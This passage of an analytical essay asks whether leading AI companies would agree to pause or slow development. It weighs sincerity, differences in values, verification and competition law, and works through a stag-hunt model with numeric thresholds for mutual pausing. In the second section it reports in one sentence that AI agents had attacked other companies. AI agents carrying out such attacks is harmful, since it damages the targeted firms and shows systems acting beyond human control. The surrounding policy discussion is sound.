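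The last suggestion is that the leaders don't mean what they say. Giansiracusa also doubted that Anthropic's call was genuine and thought that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Outsiders can't tell insincerity from distrust by the companies' conduct alone. A conditional promise would be a better test, and a company that refused to make one would need a good reason. Each company could publish the exact terms on which it would stop if the others did, and let evaluators check whether it was ready to stop.

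### Whether values are the main obstacle

Differences in values between companies explain the record poorly. When Grace asked the question in April, Altman was still known for favouring acceleration. By September, all four leaders had publicly backed some kind of pacing. Their values had probably not changed much in five months, but they had seen AI agents attack other companies, which Amodei gives as one of his two reasons. Their commercial positions had also changed, so the incident may not fully explain the shift. The companies already agree about some safety measures. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in July that everyone at the frontier thought third parties should test AI systems. But the companies have no binding limit on speed, which would require a way to check on each other and some protection from competition law and from rivals who stay out.

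The earlier stag hunt shows why these practical obstacles can matter as much as values. In that game, each of two developers values a mutual pause at 0, its own win at 1, a rival's win at −1 and a catastrophe at −9, so enmity is 0.2. If both put the chance of losing control at 15%, each should pause only if it is at least 63% sure that the other will. Halving their enmity, by raising the value of a rival's win to 0, lowers that threshold to 46%. With enmity still at 0.2, new evidence of danger that raised both developers' estimates from 15% to 20% could lower the threshold from 63% to 44%. Alternatively, if each developer starts out 50% sure that the other will pause, inspectors who would catch about four in ten secret projects could raise that confidence to 63% by finding none. Halving enmity is probably harder than finding such evidence or arranging such inspections.

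The harm a rival could do by winning matters more between states. Amodei wants to slow down more than most heads of AI companies do, but he still wants democracies to stay ahead, and he would keep chips from China while negotiating with it. The surveys give little reason to think that Americans and Chinese want very different lives. The two countries are divided here by fear of what the other government would do with overwhelming power, and by doubt that it would keep a promise not to seek that power. The effects of fear and doubt can't be separated using the record, because neither side has yet had a reliable way to check on the other. If the two governments could inspect each other's data centres, agreed that the danger was high and still refused to slow down, that would be much stronger evidence that each fears the other's victory.
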